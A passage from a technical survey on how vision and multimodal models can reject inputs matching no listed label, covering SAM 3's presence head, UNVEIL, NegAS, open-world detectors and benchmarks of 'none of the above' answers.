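The presence head, a part of the network, computes the last term once for the whole image, and all 200 candidates share it. Suppose a user asks for "dog" and one candidate gets a score of 0.9 for looking like a dog. If the presence score is 0.95, the final score is 0.86, and SAM 3 returns the mask because the result is above 0.5. If the candidate is actually a frog and the presence score is 0.1, the final score is 0.09 and SAM 3 returns nothing.

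The presence head is trained on images with and without the named concept. The candidate scores are trained only on images that contain it, because they are used to find the best match once the concept is known to be present. Also training them on images without the concept gave slightly worse results.

Much of the training data consists of **hard negatives**, phrases that don't apply to an image but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 drew masks. They resemble the near unknowns that most rejection scores fail to reject, and SAM 3 is trained to return nothing for them.

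To measure whether a model knows that a concept is present, Carion and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For each pair of an image and a phrase, it records only whether the model returned anything:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "present" and "absent" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. Suppose a phrase applies to 50 of 100 images, and the model finds 45 of those but also returns masks for 10 of the other 50. Its MCC is 1,750 / 2,487, or about 0.70. MCC is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

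The main benchmark score, cgF1, is 100 times the product of the MCC and an F1 score for how well the masks match when the concept is present, so a model can't score well by drawing excellent masks for everything.

| Experiment | Version | cgF1 | MCC | Mask F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence head | Without | 50.7 | 0.77 | 65.4% |
| Presence head | With | 52.2 | 0.82 | 63.4% |
| Hard negatives per image | 0 | 28.3 | 0.44 | 62.4% |
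| Hard negatives per image | 5 | 39.4 | 0.62 | 62.9% |
| Hard negatives per image | 30 | 43.0 | 0.68 | 62.8% |

The presence head raised the MCC by 0.05 and slightly lowered mask quality. Training the model to reject hard negatives, which are plausible but wrong phrases, raised the MCC by 0.24 without affecting the masks. The two experiments used different training runs, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the sizes of the gains indicate that hard negatives contribute more than the presence head.

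The full SAM 3 model still scored below people, with an MCC of 0.82 compared with their 0.94. Carion and colleagues had also trained a vision-language model to check SAM 3's annotations. Replacing the presence score with this checker's judgement raised the MCC to 0.86 and cgF1 from 54.0 to 61.2.

The benchmark also supports Miller and colleagues' finding that detection accuracy says little about rejection. These are the scores for boxes:

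| Model | COCO accuracy (AP) | cgF1 with absent phrases included |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| LLMDet (large) | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |

LLMDet is almost as accurate as SAM 3 on COCO but gets only about an eighth of SAM 3's score on the new benchmark. Some of that gap comes from the benchmark's rarer concepts, and SAM 3 also had the advantage of training on data that Meta collected in the same way as the benchmark.

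SAM 3 handles each phrase separately, so adding "frog" to a list can't lower the score for "dog", whereas with a softmax it can. SAM 3 may also return the same animal for both "husky" and "wolf", because it doesn't have to choose between names. For the shelter, "cat" and "dog" would be two prompts. If SAM 3 returns nothing for either, it has detected neither animal, but the picture could still contain a frog.

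### When the presence score is wrong

The presence head can fail by accepting a concept that isn't there. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited 2,146 images so that an object kept its shape and position but something in the image suggested the wrong name. For example, they gave a suitcase a giraffe's pattern and put a teddy bear in the snow. When prompted with "polar bear", SAM 3 confidently returned an accurate mask of the teddy bear. The models they tested often produced good masks for misleading names, so a good mask is not evidence that the name is right.

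SAM 3 can also reject a concept that is in the image, which Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) call the presence veto in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*. SAM 3 also outputs a map of which pixels match the phrase, and they examined this map before the presence score affected it. On photographs of camouflaged animals, SAM 3 accepted the prompt "camouflaged object" for only 2% of images. Its detections had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.01 with the true regions, while the unsuppressed map had an overlap of 0.47. Setting the presence score to 1 and changing nothing else raised the overlap of the detections to 0.47 too, so the presence score had been suppressing correct detections of many of the animals.

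The veto depends heavily on the type of concept. SAM 3 accepted a median of 99% of images for ordinary object categories, 91% for shadows, glass and mirrors, 2% for salient or camouflaged objects, and 0% for edges and skeletons (the centre lines of shapes). Most label lists contain ordinary nouns, so they should be largely safe from the veto.

SAM 3 can reject even an ordinary object because of how the prompt is worded. On a set of images of transparent objects, it accepted "glass" for 93% of them and "see-through object" for 1%, although its maps for the two phrases were almost equally good. In all 18 comparisons of a noun with a descriptive phrase, SAM 3 accepted the noun more often. An empty result for an unusual description is therefore weak evidence that the object is absent, and a developer should try the plain noun first.

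Removing the presence score doesn't solve the problem, because the model then reports nearly every requested concept as present. Wu and colleagues instead trained UNVEIL, an addition to SAM 3 that produces "promptable concept maps". The user enters a phrase such as "mirror" or "shadow" and gets either one map of the matching pixels or "none". UNVEIL learns the maps from SAM 3's second output. A separate presence decoder learns to predict whether the concept occurs, using images that people have verified not to contain it. Training this decoder can't alter the maps.

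This table shows how often each system returned something for a concept that was present, averaged over seven tasks such as finding mirrors and shadows. The last column shows how often each system returned nothing when the concept was absent. Grounded SAM 2 passes Grounding DINO's boxes to an earlier version of SAM.

| System | Returns something when present | Returns nothing when absent |
|---|---|---|
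| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3, presence score set to 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 82.8% | 38.4% |
| SAM 3, all parameters fine-tuned | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| UNVEIL | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| UNVEIL without its presence decision | 100% | 9.9% |

Grounded SAM 2 returned a mask for over 60% of the absent concepts. UNVEIL and the fine-tuned SAM 3 detect whether a concept is present about equally well, but UNVEIL produces better maps and leaves SAM 3's original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning SAM 3 lowered its cgF1 on ordinary phrases from 53.9 to 48.7.

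UNVEIL's lower figure for absent concepts comes mainly from pictures of a single animal, where it is debatable whether the animal is "salient". When an ordinary object category was absent from the image, UNVEIL returned nothing 98% of the time.

### Negative labels for detectors

SAM 3 and UNVEIL check whether a named concept is in the image. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, June 2026) instead checks whether a box drawn by the detector contains an unlisted object. It adapts negative labels, which NegLabel uses for whole images, to the detectors YOLO-World and Grounding DINO.

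A language model first suggests things that look like the known classes but mean something different. The system drops suggestions that don't match example images of the known classes, then keeps the 20 that are furthest from the known labels in meaning. The score for a box is

NegS = highest score for a known label − highest score for a negative label

Both terms are sigmoid scores. If a frog gets 0.4 for "dog" and 0.7 for the negative label "frog", its NegS is −0.3. A dog that gets 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "frog" has a NegS of 0.7.

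The full method also trains the detector's prompts on images of the known classes. YOLO-World normally strengthens the parts of an image that match the listed labels. During training, NegAS adds a second branch that strengthens the parts matching the negative labels, such as a doll or a loaf of bread in the background. This trains the prompts to give those parts low scores for every known class. The system discards the branch after training, so it doesn't slow down detection.

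The known classes in the tests were either the 20 in Pascal VOC or the 10 in the driving dataset BDD100K. The unknown images came from COCO and OpenImages. The figures are FPR95 values. WFS is a recent detector that doesn't use text.

| System | VOC / COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD / COCO | BDD / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 21.3% | 48.8% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| YOLO-World, prompts trained on known classes only | 13.9% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 15.1% |
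| YOLO-World with NegAS | 9.9% | 23.3% | 20.9% | 3.6% |
| Grounding DINO | 11.7% | 33.4% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Grounding DINO with NegAS | 7.2% | 24.3% | 17.8% | 11.5% |
| WFS | 37.5% | 11.3% | 21.8% | 7.8% |

NegAS improves both detectors on every pair of datasets. Training the prompts on the known classes alone made rejection worse on the driving data, so the negative labels contribute to the improvement. But WFS is still much better than NegAS with VOC as the known data and OpenImages as the unknown.

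The 23.3% for that pair also depends heavily on NegAS's settings. It rises to 40.6% with 10 negative labels instead of 20, and to 38.2% with 30. NegAS adds random noise to the negative embeddings during training, and the figure rises to 33.4% without the noise and to 41.9% with twice as much. The paper reports these comparisons on the same unknown images as the main results, so 23.3% is probably optimistic for a new task, as NegLabel's figure was.

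NegS is useful even without training, which matters to users who change their label lists. On an unmodified YOLO-World with VOC as the known data, it had an FPR95 of 13.5% on COCO and 38.8% on OpenImages, compared with 18.2% and 45.8% for NegLabel's score. MCM had 32.3% and 56.3%, which was worse than the detector's own scores, probably because its softmax discards how good the match is overall.

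### Finding objects that nobody listed

NegAS can only score boxes that the detector draws. If YOLO-World misses the glove on the conveyor belt, neither AUROC nor FPR95 counts the omission. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined the kind of benchmark that NegAS uses and found that omissions are common. A standard detector trained on VOC drew no boxes in 27% of the OpenImages pictures and 36% of the COCO ones. When trained on BDD100K, it drew none in 59% and 45%, respectively. They also found people and dining tables, both VOC classes, in images that were supposed to contain only unknown objects.

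They recommend reporting unknown recall, the share of unlisted objects that the system finds and marks as unknown, and also the share that it gives a listed label. In their tests, unlisted objects similar to the known classes were easier to locate but more likely to get a wrong label, while very different objects were more often missed. The system is therefore more likely to label a fox as "dog" and to miss a glove.

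Open-world detectors learn from boxes around objects of known classes and must mark any other object as "unknown". They usually have a fixed set of trained classes instead of a text list. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened to the unknown objects in one of these detectors. The detector located 61% of them and labelled them unknown, but then dropped them from its final output. This happened because it keeps only its highest-scoring boxes, and patches of background scored higher as "not a known class" than real objects did.

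NEST instead ranks boxes by how well they seem to fit an object of any kind, which the detector can learn to judge from the known classes. On one benchmark, this raised unknown recall from 14.4%, the best earlier result, to 42.5%. Recall was between 30% and 44% across all the benchmarks, so the detector still misses more than half of the unlisted objects. NEST also sorts the objects it finds into broad categories such as "animal" or "furniture", which could help a self-driving car predict that an unfamiliar object might move.

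A user can try a generic prompt with an open-vocabulary detector. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO with the prompt "object on the street" on pictures of roads with artificial objects added. The detector found some of the objects and missed others, and the results changed with similar prompts such as "object".

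The table shows what each approach should ideally return when the listed classes are "cat" and "dog".

| Approach | Frog on the floor | Empty floor | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with a background embedding | No box | No box | No cat or dog is present |
| SAM 3 or UNVEIL, prompted with each label | Nothing | Nothing | No cat or dog is present |
| NegAS | Rejects the frog if the detector has boxed it | No box | A box contains something unlisted |
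| Open-world detector such as NEST | "Unknown" box | No box | Something unlisted is present |
| Generic prompt such as "object" | Box | No box | Something is present, listed or not |

A conveyor-belt system could combine two of these, using a detector limited to the expected products and an open-world detector or generic prompt for everything else. It would then discard any "unknown" box that overlaps a confidently recognised product. Before relying on the system, the operator should put gloves, tools and broken parts on the belt and count how many it misses, since FPR95 can be low even when the system fails to detect such objects.

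## Getting a generative multimodal model to say that no label fits

A generative multimodal model's prompt includes the label list, so the animal shelter could ask, "Is this a cat or a dog?" The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Unlike CLIP, which can only rank the listed labels, it can write "neither" or "frog" even if the user didn't offer that answer.

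A developer can detect a rejection by reading the model's answer, prompting the model to state its confidence, using the probabilities of the tokens it generated, or examining the activations inside the network.

### Three ways to present the labels

Kisel and colleagues use three formats. In the open-world format, the model names the object freely, and its answer is matched to a class afterwards. In the multiple-choice format, the model chooses from four options, one of which is always correct. In the closed-world format, the prompt lists all 1,000 ImageNet class names.

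The models gave off-list answers only in the closed-world format, never when choosing among four options. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. LLaVA-OneVision gave the most, and mapping them to the nearest class raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8%. Treating every off-list answer as a rejection would therefore reject many images that the model had recognised correctly.

These figures use Kisel and colleagues' corrected labels, which list every ImageNet class visible in an image. The correction changed the generative models' accuracy more than that of other classifiers:

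| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | Generative | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | Generative | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Contrastive | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |

Up to 4.3 points of each gain come from images that no ImageNet label fits, because any answer to those counts as correct. Without those images, GPT-4o's corrected accuracy is about 81.6% and SigLIP 2's is about 86.5%. SigLIP 2 is still ahead, but by less than it was with the original labels.

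### The absent-answer test

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test much like Miller and colleagues' removal of the true label. It deletes the correct option from multiple-choice questions about images, leaving 820 questions with no right answer. A model passes if it answers "none of the above", declines to answer, or gives something close to the deleted option. The test also repeats each question with the options in a different order, and the model has to pass every time.

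A model that always refuses would get a perfect score on questions that lack the right option. The main measure is therefore dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model rejects such a question and also answers the original version correctly.

Miyai and colleagues tried three prompts. The first doesn't mention refusal, the second adds the option "None of the above", and the third adds an instruction to give that answer if all the options are wrong. The table shows dual accuracy, with each model's ordinary accuracy as an upper limit.

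| Model | Upper limit | No mention of refusal | Added option | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 76.7% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

No wording worked best for every model. The instruction sharply lowered CogVLM's score because the model answered "None of the above" even to most of the ordinary questions. The added option lowered LLaVA-NeXT 34B's score because the model rarely chose it. Miyai and colleagues suspect that the model's training data had no questions with "None of the above" as the right answer. The prompt also required the reply to be only an option's letter, which may have stopped the model from declining in its own words.

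Training helped more than prompting. After fine-tuning on 10,000 questions, some of them unanswerable, LLaVA-NeXT 34B reached a dual accuracy of 63.8% on the absent-answer test. Dual accuracy was higher, at 73.3%, when the options had nothing to do with the image. The absent-answer test is harder because the remaining options are plausible, just as CLIP's known labels are plausible for near unknowns.

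Wang, Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on questions about videos (*When No Answer Is Correct*, June 2026). When the prompt didn't mention refusal, every model noticed the missing answer less than 3% of the time. With a "None of the above" option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 60.6% of the questions in one dataset and GPT-4o for 31.0%. Most of the smaller open models stayed below 30%. Their confidence hardly fell when the right answer was removed, so a confidence threshold would also have missed many of these errors.

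Asking the models to check each option against the video helped. Qwen3-VL 8B's detection rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, but its average response grew from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. The 2025 version of *Unsolvable Problem Detection* also found that step-by-step reasoning helped, specifically in models limited by their language ability.

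The video study measured ordinary accuracy without the "None of the above" option, so its detection rates don't show how many answerable questions the models would refuse if the option were always available, as it would be in a working system.

### When one added line is enough

Wang and Nalisnick (2025) report the most encouraging results in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* They asked models to sort 3,000 ImageNet photographs into the ten broad categories of CIFAR-10, such as "dog" and "automobile". They added one line to the prompt, instructing the model to answer "unknown" if it couldn't confidently classify the image. Of the 3,000 images, 1,200 belonged to none of the categories.

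In a second test, the models had to label heart traces (ECGs) as normal or abnormal and reject drawings of random lines. Wang and Nalisnick report precision and recall, from which the error rates in this table follow:

| Model | Unlisted photographs accepted | Listed photographs refused | Random lines accepted | Real ECGs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 28.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 7% |
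| Qwen 2 7B | 24.3% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 89% |

The last three models did very well on the photographs, with few wrong refusals and no threshold to set. But ten broad categories are an easy test, and MCM also did well on a ten-class list, with an FPR95 of 5%.

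The two models that were best at rejecting photographs of unlisted classes also refused to label most of the real ECG traces. The prompt allowed them to answer "unknown" if they couldn't classify a trace, so they may have been following instructions. A hospital would still count these refusals as failures, because every real trace fits one of the two labels. Like the tayra when "tayra" is on the list, an ECG belongs to a listed class but is unfamiliar to the model. Permission to answer "unknown" lets the model reject it for being unfamiliar.

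Lack of knowledge can also have the opposite effect. When the models sorted galaxies by shape, they made more mistakes on images that human volunteers disagreed about, but permission to refuse barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick suggest a way to predict whether such permission will help, without using labelled images. The model describes the same picture 20 times with some randomness, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the descriptions. The score rose as photographs became noisier, and it was higher for photographs the models refused to label. It stayed flat for galaxies, which suggests the models didn't detect the ambiguity.

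Some models, particularly Llama and Qwen 2, were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports less encouraging results from giving models an explicit "unknown" option. Most models rarely chose it when asked whether an object was present in a degraded image.

### How refusal varies with the question

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a much wider range of questions, from a benchmark of more than 41,000 image-question pairs. Some questions can't be answered from the image. Others contain something misleading but can still be answered, so they show which models refuse too readily.

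One category of unanswerable question assumes something false about the picture, as when a shelter asks "What breed is this dog?" about a frog. The first three columns give scores for these questions in three formats. Each score averages how often the model refused and how well it explained the refusal. The last column shows how well the model answered open questions that had a misleading premise but could still be answered.

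| Model | False premise, yes/no | False premise, multiple choice | False premise, open question | Answerable, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 22.0 | 86.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.3 | 28.5 | 86.5 | 74.3 |
| o1 | 71.8 | 22.8 | 43.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.8 | 5.3 | 35.0 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 61.5 |

Multiple choice, the format closest to a label list, gave the lowest score on questions with false premises for 16 of the 18 models. But when the answer depended on something hidden or outside the frame, it gave the highest score for 16 of the 18 models. On those questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.5 with multiple choice and 28.5 without options.

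Larger models weren't reliably better, and models with low refusal scores weren't necessarily good at answering. Claude Opus 4.6 scored poorly on both kinds of open question. Few of MMOOC's questions resemble sorting photographs into ten categories, so these results don't contradict Wang and Nalisnick's, but they suggest that a prompt that works for one task may not work for another.

### Missing evidence in the model's activations

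A model may have useful information about whether it can answer without including that information in its text. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In one version of each pair, the viewer can determine the outcome. In the other, a wall hides it, for example, or the video stops too early. Their score is

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct refusals − wrong refusals)

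where accuracy and wrong refusals are rates on the answerable videos, and correct refusals are the rate on the unanswerable ones. A model that always refuses scores zero, and so does one that never refuses.

The best of 16 models scored only 0.292 when the prompt didn't mention refusal. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. The classifiers could tell answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, even on a kind of physics scene they weren't trained on. That figure is slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the test scenes to choose which layer to read. Changing the activations in one layer could also make the model refuse more or less often, so the information affects the answer.

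Telling the models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient brought out much of this ability:

| Model | Correct refusals, before | After | Wrong refusals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 86% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

The instruction reduced the two larger models' answers only slightly, but it led the small Gemma model to refuse a quarter of the answerable videos. The questions are about what happens in a scene, so the result may not carry over to choosing labels. An image can show a frog clearly when "frog" isn't on the list, and the model then has to detect a missing label rather than missing visual evidence.

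Token probabilities are a simpler internal signal. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared them with stated confidence in two small models that identified dishes from four options. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% under every condition, even in very dark images where its accuracy fell to 22%.

With strong glare, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 69%, compared with 91% for the average token probability. In the darkest images, both were poor, at 68% and 62% respectively. Each condition had only about 100 images, and the model often made very few mistakes, so some of the other figures depend on one or two errors. The right dish was always among the options, so the study measures how well the signals detect mistakes and doesn't test whether they detect unlisted classes.

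### What each signal costs in wrong refusals

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these signals on one model, LLaVA-1.6 7B, using the absent-answer test. The paper's own method, also called Dr. No, changes the model's activations before it answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

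To find the relevant features, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. They made some questions unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right answer. They then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly refused, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations. While the model reads the prompt, Dr. No changes its activations h to

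h + g × α × (v_refuse − v_answer)

where each v is the sum of the directions of the top three features of that kind, and α sets the strength. The gate g is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the refusal features are already active, which limits the effect on answerable questions.

| Method | Correct when the answer is listed | Refuses when it is missing | Both (dual accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 81.1% | 32.3% | 24.6% |
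| Instruction to refuse | 75.7% | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| Stated confidence | 80.7% | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| Model judges its own answer | 59.2% | 77.7% | 38.7% |
| Token probability | 61.6% | 78.7% | 41.3% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 68.1% | 66.8% | 36.9% |
| Fixed bonus for the refusal option | 77.9% | 46.3% | 37.5% |
| Dr. No | 80.4% | 40.9% | 30.2% |
| Dr. No with the instruction | 75.1% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

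Token probability has the highest dual accuracy, but it works by discarding answers the model has already given, and the fall from 81.1% to 61.6% means that it discarded about a quarter of the correct ones. Dr. No discards almost no correct answers but misses most of the absent-answer questions. It did better when the image didn't match the question, where its dual accuracy of 57.6% was the best of all the methods. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that its features mainly detect such mismatches. In an absent-answer question, the image and question do match, and only the right option is missing.

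Adding a fixed bonus to the score of the refusal option is much simpler than Dr. No and worked better on this test. It lowered ordinary accuracy by only 3.2 points. Unlike a plain "none of the above" option, it also gives the developer a setting to adjust. The shelter could raise the bonus until the system refused 5% of its known cat and dog pictures, just as it would set a threshold for CLIP.

An instruction to refuse has no such setting, and its effect is hard to predict. On another set of questions, UNK-VQA, the same kind of instruction raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 93.8% but lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 6.1%.

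The methods also differ in what they require. A developer can give any model an instruction or ask it to state its confidence. Token probabilities are available for open models but not for every commercial one. Dr. No requires access to the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder trained on that model. Hasanov and colleagues also set the thresholds and strengths using separate unanswerable questions, which a developer would have to write or collect.

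### Comparison with CLIP on the same images

*Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) tested generative models and a small OpenCLIP model on the same images, with 200 ImageNet classes as the label list. When the prompt contained only those labels, the generative models often responded to unknown images with labels that weren't on the list. The researchers therefore added the class "none of these classes" and asked the models to give a confidence for every label. The rejection score is the highest confidence among the known labels, after a softmax that includes the rejection class.

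| Model | Valid responses | Accuracy | FPR95, NINCO (near) | FPR95, SSB-Hard (near) | FPR95, iNaturalist (far) | AUROC, all unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 71.5% | 42.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 89.8% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9% | 88.8% | 21.6% | 55.2% | 1.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 86.1% | 52.9% | 78.4% | 9.2% | 73.7% |
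| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 88.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.1% |

GPT-4o accepted far fewer near unknowns than OpenCLIP did, although its accuracy on the known classes was only slightly higher. Larger CLIP models reject near unknowns better than smaller ones, so some of the gap may come from the choice of OpenCLIP model.

InternVL2's AUROC on iNaturalist was 95.6% even though its FPR95 was 100%, probably because many images had tied scores. If more than 5% of known images share the lowest possible score, any threshold that keeps 95% of them also accepts every other image. CLIP's similarities rarely tie, so its threshold is easier to adjust.

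The table also leaves out responses that didn't follow the required format, including 14.5% of GPT-4o's. A working system would have to ask the model again or reject those images. If it rejected them, and misformatted responses were as common for known images as they were overall, it would reject about 19% of known images instead of 5%.

A system can also combine the two kinds of model. In *CLIP-UP*, Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) join the question to each option and embed the result with a version of CLIP. They then multiply each text embedding by the image embedding, entry by entry. Summing the products would give the usual similarity, but keeping them separate preserves more detail. A small trained layer turns the products into one extra input for the generative model, whose weights don't change.

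If the right answer is missing, no option should match the image well, and the extra input signals this to the model. Vardi and colleagues report that adding it improved refusals in several models without affecting other tasks. The signal still depends on CLIP's similarities, so it would probably help the shelter more with a frog than with a fox, which matches "dog" fairly well.
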